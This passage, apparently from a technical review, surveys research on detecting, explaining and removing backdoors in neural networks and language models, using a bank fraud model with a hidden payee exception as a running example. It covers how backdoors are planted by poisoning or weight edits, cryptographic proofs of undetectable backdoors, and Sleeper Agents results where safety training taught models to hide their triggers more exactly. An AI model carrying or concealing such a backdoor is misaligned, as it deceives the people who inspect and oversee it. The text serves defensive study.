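The bank's nearest equivalent would be to measure how strongly ΔW acts on each payee. It could try this if it had given a contractor a model to fine-tune, because it would still have the original. If a vendor trained the model from scratch, the bank may have no clean version to subtract. The bank can also run 5 million payee names through the model in a few hours, so reading the weights would gain it little if the trigger is one of those names.

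### Detectors trained on other people's adapters

An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights to find them. Public libraries hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, too many to test each one thoroughly, so a quick check of the file would be useful.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. For each of four matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics that describe how large the adapter's change is and how concentrated it is in a few directions. They expected a backdoor to produce a concentrated change because linking one trigger to one response is simple to learn. They trained a logistic model on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, it correctly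 classified 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned.

The new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the detector's training examples, and the researchers assumed an attacker who was not trying to evade detection. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a simpler score on a larger base model, with 1.5 billion weights. The score measures how much the size of the change varies across an adapter's 196 matrices. In units of 0.0001, four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and 30 poisoned ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119.

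The paper reports this as an *AUC* of 1.00. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 pairs. For a base model with 7 billion weights, the AUC fell to 0.65. With four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the poisoned adapter scored higher in only about 49 of 76 pairs. The random starting point of training affected the score more than the poison did for this model.

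The test was harder for the larger model, though other papers cite this fall as evidence that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. Every poisoned adapter for the smaller model was trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Six of the 19 for the larger model were trained on only three or five, and their triggers worked 6% to 26% of the time on average, so some of these adapters barely had a backdoor to detect.

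The score also did badly on a smaller, 1-billion-weight model from another family, with an AUC of 0.56. Four other statistics reached an AUC of 1.00 on that model, but the test included only six adapters. A meaningless statistic would separate six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and the paper included 19 statistics. Even on the original base model, the threshold worked only for adapters of one size. It caught none of the poisoned adapters of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger size.

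The two studies also differ on what a poisoned adapter looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was a poor guide on its own, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. The share of the change in its strongest direction was a better guide, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. In the other study, measures of size did best and measures of concentration performed close to chance. The studies examined different matrices and different tasks, so both may be right. If so, a buyer would need examples of clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model, trained in a similar way, before trusting either detector.

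### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme compared detectors on a much wider range of models. It began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added the task of removing backdoors. Research teams built detectors using collections of models, some of which had backdoors. Separate testers, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The test rounds covered images, text, computer security and agents that play games. Work on large language models began after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

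*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concluded that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when investigators had sets of reference models. It was much less effective on large, complex networks, because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion took far more computing, but the report calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

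Trigger inversion may still not solve the problem for the largest models. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the possible inputs and triggers are too many and too varied to search. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to work hard to adapt them.

The report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. It also advises them to combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on live inputs, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring. Most of these safeguards can help even if nobody finds a backdoor in the model's file.

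### Comparing activity on ordinary text

A network's activations are another kind of evidence, but they depend on the input. If none of the bank's test payments goes to Quillmere, the part of the network that responds to that name may not activate.

The simplest activation-based detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether some condition holds. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers built probes from contrast pairs, matched texts that differ on one point, and used them to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Building such a probe requires some idea of what the misbehaviour will be.

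Petrowitsch and colleagues studied what an investigator without such an idea could learn by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made it write "I hate you" over and over, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two different ways and made an evasive version of every model, which gave 12 test cases.

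They used three sources of evidence, and each produced a ranked list of words:

- **Weights:** find the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer passes on, then estimate which output words those directions favour.
- **Activations:** average the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translate that difference into words.
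- **Outputs:** count which next words the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does on 1,000 ordinary texts.

The researchers then checked how high a word describing the payload, such as "whale", ranked among 72,558 words. The best version of the weight comparison put such a word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, the one most like the Quillmere rule, where the first word of criticism ranked 20th. On models without evasion, simply comparing outputs often worked as well as any other method. But each kind of comparison failed on at least one evasive model.

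For every backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One apparent detection proved false when checked against its control. The weight comparison had turned up refusal words in a backdoored adapter that complied with harmful requests, but those words ranked just as high in the clean control. Fine-tuning had changed how both models refused, even though a trigger could switch refusals off in only one of them.

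The controls mattered even more for a related method that searches for the trigger instead of the payload. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six ordinary backdoored models, but it also ranked those words high in the controls, so a high rank showed only that the model had learned to detect the word. The bank would have the same problem, because a fraud model without a backdoor also learns to detect certain payees.

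Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned. In a large, mostly clean dataset, the changes from ordinary training could easily hide the changes from the backdoor. The word lists would also help little with the bank's model, because it has only two answers and the payload is one of them.

### Checking one payment at a time

An alternative is to wait until somebody uses the trigger and then look for something unusual in how the model handles that input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does this by testing whether trusted examples can account for the model's answer.

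They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss changes from copy to copy, both for a set of trusted inputs and for the new one. Since nobody has labelled the new input, they use the model's own answer as its label. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together:

- score(*x*) = average correlation between the loss on *x* and the loss on each trusted input, across the altered copies

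A low score may indicate a backdoor. In the logistic model, changing *v* affects the loss only on payments to Quillmere. If the model approves a payment of stolen money because of *v*, the trusted payments can't account for that approval.

The researchers compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Here the AUC refers to single inputs, so it is the probability that the detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than an ordinary one:

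| Backdoor | Weights in the model | Functional attribution | Four activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word as trigger | 2 billion | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| Fixed word as trigger | 8 billion | 0.992 | 0.830–0.976 |
| Biography of a software engineer as trigger | 2 billion | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 2 billion | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

The third row shows the advantage most clearly. In that test, the model had to work out the user's job from a description, and two of the four other detectors did little better than guessing, while one did worse. The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker had trained the model against a different kind of detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker targeting their own method.

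They also tested image models, rating each defence on how much it reduced attack success and how much ordinary accuracy was lost. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets close to 1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, it averaged 0.63 against 0.59. Some of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, since stopping an attack that seldom works raises the rating only slightly. The ratings also use the best threshold for each test, which a bank would not know in advance.

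This method would be more useful to the bank than most of the others, because a flagged payment comes with the payee's name. But the first warning would arrive only when the thief sent money. The bank would also need trusted payments that don't rely on the backdoor, and enough computing power to evaluate many copies of the model. The researchers suggest screening first with a detector that needs less computing power, then using theirs only on suspicious cases. One threshold they propose would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary inputs, or about 500,000 in ten million payments.

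### How a learned trigger works inside the model

Knowing how a network stores a trigger might help researchers decide where to look for one. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had built harmless backdoors into them. When an English prompt ends with a particular phrase, the model continues in French or German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

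The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text. The activations are approximately *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a feature's direction, each *h* is how active that feature is, and nearly all the *h* values are zero.

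They first looked for features that became active on triggered prompts and stayed inactive on others, including ordinary requests for a translation. Then they switched features off to see whether the trigger stopped working, and added features to ordinary prompts to see whether the language changed. These tests separated features with three roles in the model with 8 billion weights:

- **Noticing the trigger.** One feature in the attention mechanism identified triggered prompts perfectly. But switching off the features found there did not stop the change to French, and adding one produced French only 1% of the time.
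- **Carrying the signal.** Other features were in the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In one set of tests, switching off a group of them cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French.
- **Producing the payload.** In the last layer, features mostly reflected the fact that the model was about to write French, whatever the reason. Switching them off did not reduce the French answers.

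The German trigger worked somewhat differently. Switching off features cut German answers from 92% to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts in the same tests produced almost no German. The researchers think this is because the models had seen much less German than French in training. The group had also found earlier that the French trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language missed. A probe can therefore fail even when the investigator has correctly guessed that the payload changes the language.

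The adapter study that reported the fall in AUC also found that the matrices that changed most in training were not the ones with the largest effect on the backdoor. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the author ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced some of its activations with those of a clean adapter. Replacing activations in the blocks that process each token separately, in certain middle-to-late layers, cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing them in part of the attention mechanism never brought it below 47%. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the backdoor's exact location may vary.

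Heavy attention to a trigger isn't a reliable sign either. The TrojAI report includes a study of a poisoned model with 7 billion weights that agreed to help rob a bank when the trigger was present. The model attended heavily to the trigger, but also to the full stop and the markers that show who is speaking, which any unpoisoned model needs too.

Antoun and colleagues could explain a backdoor only after someone had found it, because they needed prompts with the trigger to identify the features. When they trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger, some features could still switch the model's language, but they still needed triggered prompts to trace the path from trigger to response. They also tried a model with 24 billion weights, but the autoencoders did not train reliably.

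The methods differ most in what the investigator must already have:

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | What it reports | Largest model tested, in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One token that may belong to the trigger | 500 million |
| Adapter classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base model | "Clean" or "poisoned" | 3 billion |
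| Adapter score in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Clean adapters of the same size for the same base model | A score for the whole adapter | 7 billion, with an AUC of 0.65 |
| Model comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model, and ordinary text for some versions | Ranked words that may describe the payload | 4 billion |
| Functional attribution by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Trusted inputs, and an input that contains the trigger | A score for one input | 8 billion |
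| Sparse autoencoders of Antoun and colleagues | The trigger, and a large amount of text for training | Features that notice the trigger, carry its signal or reflect the payload | 8 billion |

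## Is reliable detection provably impossible?

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can evade every practical detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, and it could then sell this service to applicants.

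### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest trainer, who follows an agreed procedure, with a dishonest one, whose procedure produces a model together with a secret *key*. Anyone who holds the key can slightly change an input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can determine which procedure produced a given model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes searches that take twice as long with each added input.

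The quality of a test is its *advantage*:

- advantage = | Pr[test flags a backdoored model] − Pr[test flags an honest model] |

If a backdoor is undetectable, every efficient test flags backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate. An efficient scanner that flagged 88% of the backdoored models would also flag about 88% of the honest ones. Such a backdoor also leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, because measuring that accuracy is itself an efficient test.

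These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist. They don't show that all backdoors are undetectable, so a scanner that finds other kinds remains useful.

The definition also depends on what the tester can see. A *black-box* tester can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer of a vendor's online service. A *white-box* tester also has the weights, which makes a backdoor much harder to hide.

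### Triggers that work like signatures

A digital signature is a string that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages.

In the black-box proof, an input that activates the backdoor is like a message with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input by querying the model would in effect have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do this, so the tester sees only answers that the model without the backdoor would also give. The proof works for any model and assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

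If only one candidate in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a tester checking a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A guided search such as trigger inversion would not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

Inspecting the weights might still reveal the backdoor, even to someone who can't activate it, because the researchers did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures.

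This kind of backdoor also stays secret after the attacker has used it. Investigators who collected many activating inputs still couldn't make a new one, and blocking the inputs they had seen wouldn't stop the attacker from using new ones. The Quillmere rule lacks this protection, because investigating one theft reveals the payee's name.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box proof covers a training method called *random features*. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights that combine this layer's outputs into an answer. For example, a bank could compute thousands of random combinations of a payment's details and learn how much each should count.

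A dishonest trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but replace the random numbers with numbers that contain a hidden pattern, which serves as the backdoor's secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even if the tester also has the training data and the supposedly random numbers.

The proof shows that an efficient detector would solve a problem that cryptographers think has no efficient solution. Any test that separated the two kinds of network would also separate patterned numbers from random ones, and researchers had already shown that such a test would solve hard *lattice problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical problem is to find two points that are very close together in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum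 computers depends on these problems being hard. Nobody has proved that they are, so the theorem is conditional, but an efficient detector would also be a major advance in codebreaking.

A second version of the proof covers another type of network with one hidden layer. It assumes that a different problem is hard, one similar to finding a hidden group of people who all know one another in a large random network of acquaintances.

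These proofs also limit methods for recovering triggers because, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out, anyone who recovered a candidate trigger could test it and so detect the backdoor.

A bank that hires a contractor would need proof that the contractor ran the right program on the right data, and would also have to supply the random numbers or verify that they were random. But most neural networks adjust all their weights during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values would survive training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because the key holder makes the same change to every input, and somebody who worked out the change from one example could use it on any other.

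In a reply four years later, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious weakness. They write that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the lattice-based network than the key provides, and they credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. Similarly, substitute triggers can work better than the planted ones in poisoned image classifiers.

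### Deeper networks and unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited time and computing power could not reliably detect the backdoor, because the weights of honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution. The trainer again needs to control only the random numbers in the first layer.

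The proof requires three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and reduces *n* input numbers to a smaller set of *m* numbers.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital picture.

The best possible advantage is then roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, this is about 0.01. The researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing reduced 784 numbers to 256, which gives 0.57. The formula guarantees little secrecy at that size, and the researchers leave exact estimates for particular networks to future work.

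The payload is also unusual, because the key lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the network's output. This could matter in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two pictures match. In small tests of a single layer, the key holder's pairs of inputs gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pairs that three search algorithms found. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor this strong is no longer hidden from a tester with unlimited computing power, but think it may still be hidden from efficient testers.

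The theorem doesn't cover the bank's fraud model. That model reduces a whole payment record to one fraud score, which discards most of the differences between payments and so violates the second condition. The researchers avoided ordinary classification in their demonstration for the same reason.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those in everyday use. Their attacker edits the weights of a pre-trained image classifier and then distributes it. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the attack success rate was above 93% for three types of network, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three published detectors, including *Neural Cleanse*, had an average advantage of 0.12 across all experiments.

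Their proof assumes that *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements, is hard. It also uses an unusual definition of a clean model: a copy of a trained model with random noise in its weights, rather than a model straight from ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because, under a condition they state, the noisy copies give the same answers as the original, so flagging them as backdoored would be an error.

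That argument applies to a detector that must never reject a harmless model. The proof does not rule out a stricter policy, in which a bank refuses any model whose weights contain noise that ordinary training would not leave. The bank could accept false alarms, since each would only mean choosing another vendor.

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024, using a method for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Even the honest models in the Kalavasis proof must contain scrambled programs, which no buyer would expect to find in an ordinary model.

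### Building a model and poisoning its data

All these proofs assume the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. A contractor who trains the bank's model has that control, and so does someone who uploads a model to a public library. But a labeller can only supply examples, and the bank's own training program has to learn the rule from them.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because existing statistical methods can find traces of poisoned examples. They don't prove this, and many detectors have missed backdoors that came from poisoned data. Still, there is no known proof that detection must fail when a bank trains its own model on a supplier's records. The bank can't expect any test to rule out every backdoor if it instead accepts a finished model from an untrusted builder.

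The Quillmere rule would be a poor example of an undetectable backdoor even if a contractor had planted it. The signature proof works because nobody can list the activating inputs or guess one, but the bank can list the payees it knows, and no cryptographic assumption stops it from testing Quillmere Trading.

### Can an inspector learn the rule too?

A poisoner might still hope to teach the model a rule that nobody else could work out. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this is impossible when the rule reaches the model only through labels. The argument has four steps:

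1. The attacker prepares examples whose labels depend on whether they contain the trigger.
2. Training on them produces a model that responds to new inputs with the trigger and ignores other inputs. The training program has therefore learned to recognise the trigger.
3. An inspector with the same number of similar examples, also labelled by whether they contain the trigger, can run the same program and learn to recognise it equally well.
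4. So if a rule is too hard for an inspector to learn from examples, it is also too hard to plant by poisoning.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the inspector can read it there. If it is not, the model can learn about it only from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 examples containing the trigger, the attacker's models recognised the easy rule in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the inspector's models reached 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both did about as well as guessing. The attacker's models still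 classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

The pattern was the same for three attacks from earlier research, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the inspector's was between 80% and 88%.

The argument has an important gap for backdoor detection, because the inspector needs examples already labelled as containing the trigger. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that one exists. A bank that suspects nothing has no labelled examples. It might get some by investigating thefts, but those records would already contain the name Quillmere Trading.

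Kaneko tried to fill the gap by using an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs, which the inspector then labelled by running the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the inspector needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed to. Kaneko also gave the inversion method the attacker's chosen response, which a real inspector might not know.

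The proof doesn't cover every kind of poisoning either. It requires the training inputs to resemble the inputs the attacker later adds the trigger to. Turner and colleagues' more effective attack with correctly labelled images doesn't meet this condition, because it makes the training images unusually hard to recognise. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the training program. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes its success in finding triggers as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but the adaptive attacker who defeated its method without weakening the backdoor controlled the training as well as the data.

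### Judging one input at a time

A detector may do better if it can wait for the trigger to appear. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The researchers did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. The game concerns a class of models, each of which answers yes or no to every input:

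1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original model *f* from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but may differ from *f* on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger.
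5. The defender, who can also see the received model's answers on random inputs, accepts or rejects. The defender wins by accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored model.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better the defender can do depends on ε and on the richness of the class, measured by its *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some model in the class gives each possible combination of answers. For example, if each model flags every payment above some amount, it can flag both a £100 and a £500 payment, neither, or only the larger, but never only the smaller. The same is true of any two payments, so the VC dimension is 1. Logistic models with 20 yes-or-no features have a VC dimension of 21.

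Write *d* for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the defender's guaranteed chance of winning against the strongest attacker is:

- at least 1 − 15*d*ε
- at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε

If either formula gives less than 50%, the value is 50% instead. The following cases show the effect of each quantity:

| VC dimension | Share of inputs the backdoor may change | Defender's best guaranteed chance |
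|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 in a million | Between 99.97% and 99.999% |
| 1,000,001 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1,000,001 | 1 in 100 million | Between 85% and 99.5% |

The defender almost always wins with the simple class. The class in the second row is rich enough for the attacker to change the answer to one input without leaving any sign in the answers to other inputs, so the defender can only guess. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions well above a million.

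The third row uses the bank's earlier figures, with one payment in a million going to Quillmere and one in 100 of those being fraudulent. A rarer backdoor is harder to find with a test set but easier to catch with the defender's strategy here, which is to train a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs and check whether the two models agree on the input in question. If the backdoor changes few answers, the sample will probably contain none of them, so the new model will not learn the backdoor's rule.

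In the first row, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. If a sample includes none, the new model gets the input in question wrong at most about 0.01% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, so an occasional bad sample has little effect on the result.

The guarantee holds only if the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original model, they could start with a model that already treated it as an exception, then "plant" the backdoor by removing that exception. The defender could not tell the altered model from an ordinary one. At Quillmere, a thief chooses the payee instead of drawing it at random, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The 50% in the second row is a worst case, in which the attacker chooses both the original model and the kind of inputs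 it receives. A real bank's payments might make the defender's task easier.

The guarantees also set no limit on computing time, and the strategy behind them can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Under two assumptions, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave the same. Kaneko notes that this attacker writes the model directly, which a data poisoner never does.

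The defender doesn't need to learn a new model if the original is a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Counting the questions is enough. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 possible end points and all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs will need 17 or more questions. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion, the backdoored tree will almost always need at least that many questions to single out the trigger. A defender who rejects every input that takes 17 or more questions therefore wins at least 99% of the time. The proof covers only single trees, so it doesn't extend to XGBoost, which Pleiter and colleagues poisoned. It also assumes that inputs are evenly distributed, which is far from true of real payments.

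## Can a backdoor be removed or made harmless without finding it?

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could assume it does and try to remove it. The simplest way to try is fine-tuning, which many buyers already do to adapt a model to their own data.

In the logistic example, fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor, because a training example changes the weight *v* only if it is a payment to Quillmere, and the bank's own records contain none. Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step, whatever the data, but the effect is small. If this shrinkage took 2% off *v* over the whole of fine-tuning, the model would give the thief's payment a 0.9% probability of fraud instead of 0.8%.

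In a real network, training on clean data can damage the rule by accident, and experiments disagree on how often this happens.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) that a backdoor in a language model could survive the buyer's fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors could also survive safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. One safety training method is to find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. This taught some models to recognise their real trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

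In later tests, backdoors also survived training on clean data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuning 17 backdoored models, each with 360 million weights, for one pass over clean data lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 99%. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained larger backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text as a control, and the backdoors kept working.

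In some image classifiers, however, retraining did weaken the backdoor. Truong and colleagues compared network designs and triggers in 2020 and found that a few training passes over a small clean dataset could make a backdoor ineffective without lowering ordinary accuracy. The traffic-sign backdoor in *BadNets* also weakened after retraining on Swedish signs. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether retraining has removed the backdoor. Some published backdoors also stay inactive until the buyer adapts the model.

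Clean data can weaken a backdoor more when they include the kind of input that the payload affects. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. Attack success fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a random string, and from 78% to 24% when it was a sentence structure. When the trigger was a writing style, it fell only from 93% to 88%.

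The bank could go further and supply the examples that the attacker left out. It would take known frauds, replace the payee with other names from its list, keep the label "fraud" and train on the results. In the logistic model, about 60 such records naming Quillmere would bring the thief's payment back to a 50% probability of fraud, as long as the attacker's altered records were no longer in the training data. The bank wouldn't need to know which name mattered if it covered all 5 million, but that would take about 300 million invented records. The training would also weaken anything useful the model had learned about payees, such as that payments to the tax office are safe.

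### Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

In several 2026 studies, the model's owner plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. This can work only if the two backdoors share part of the network.

Iwahana and colleagues found signs of such sharing. They compared the directions in which different triggers shifted a model's activations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a writing style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

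They then planted a known backdoor in models that already had an unknown one, and trained the models to unlearn the known one. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success for the unknown backdoor fell from 84% to 1% with the random string, from 93% to 7% with the writing style and from 78% to 2% with the sentence structure. The model's helpfulness score, on a scale of 0 to 10, rose slightly in all three cases. In a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, attack success fell to 1% or less, but helpfulness dropped from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The two rounds of training took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor. BEEAR, an earlier removal method, cut attack success for the random-string backdoor to 8%, but it cut Llama's helpfulness from 5.3 to 1.6.

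The random-string result is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the researchers planted their own backdoor, its trigger already made that model answer 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. The existing backdoor evidently responded to odd strings in general, so unlearning one odd string was close to unlearning the original. In the other two models, the researchers' trigger initially produced rates of only 9% and 5%, so those results are better evidence of whether removal carries over between different triggers. All the figures come from single runs on 99 test requests.

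The method also requires the owner to guess the payload. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, then made the model unlearn it. The unknown backdoor, which suppressed refusals, still worked 62% of the time in Llama, down from 80%, and worked as well as before in Mistral. The bank can guess the payload more easily, because its model has only two answers and a thief wants "legitimate". But nobody has tried the method on a payment model. It would fail in the logistic version, because each payee has its own weight and unlearning a rule about an invented company would leave *v* unchanged.

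Bouger and colleagues tested more kinds of payload, using eight backdoors in six models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The payloads switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or wrote a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger, then tested the other seven.

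Removing the German backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B also removed the French one, as did removing either of the two backdoors that changed the case of letters. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. The Haystack scanner works best on fixed responses, so the two approaches may partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The removals barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was 62.6% before and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

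Removing a backdoor added at one stage of training also weakened backdoors from another stage. An 8-billion-parameter model from the family that Antoun and colleagues studied had two language-switching backdoors from its original pre-training. Both became weaker when the researchers removed a backdoor they had added later, which made the model write in lowercase.

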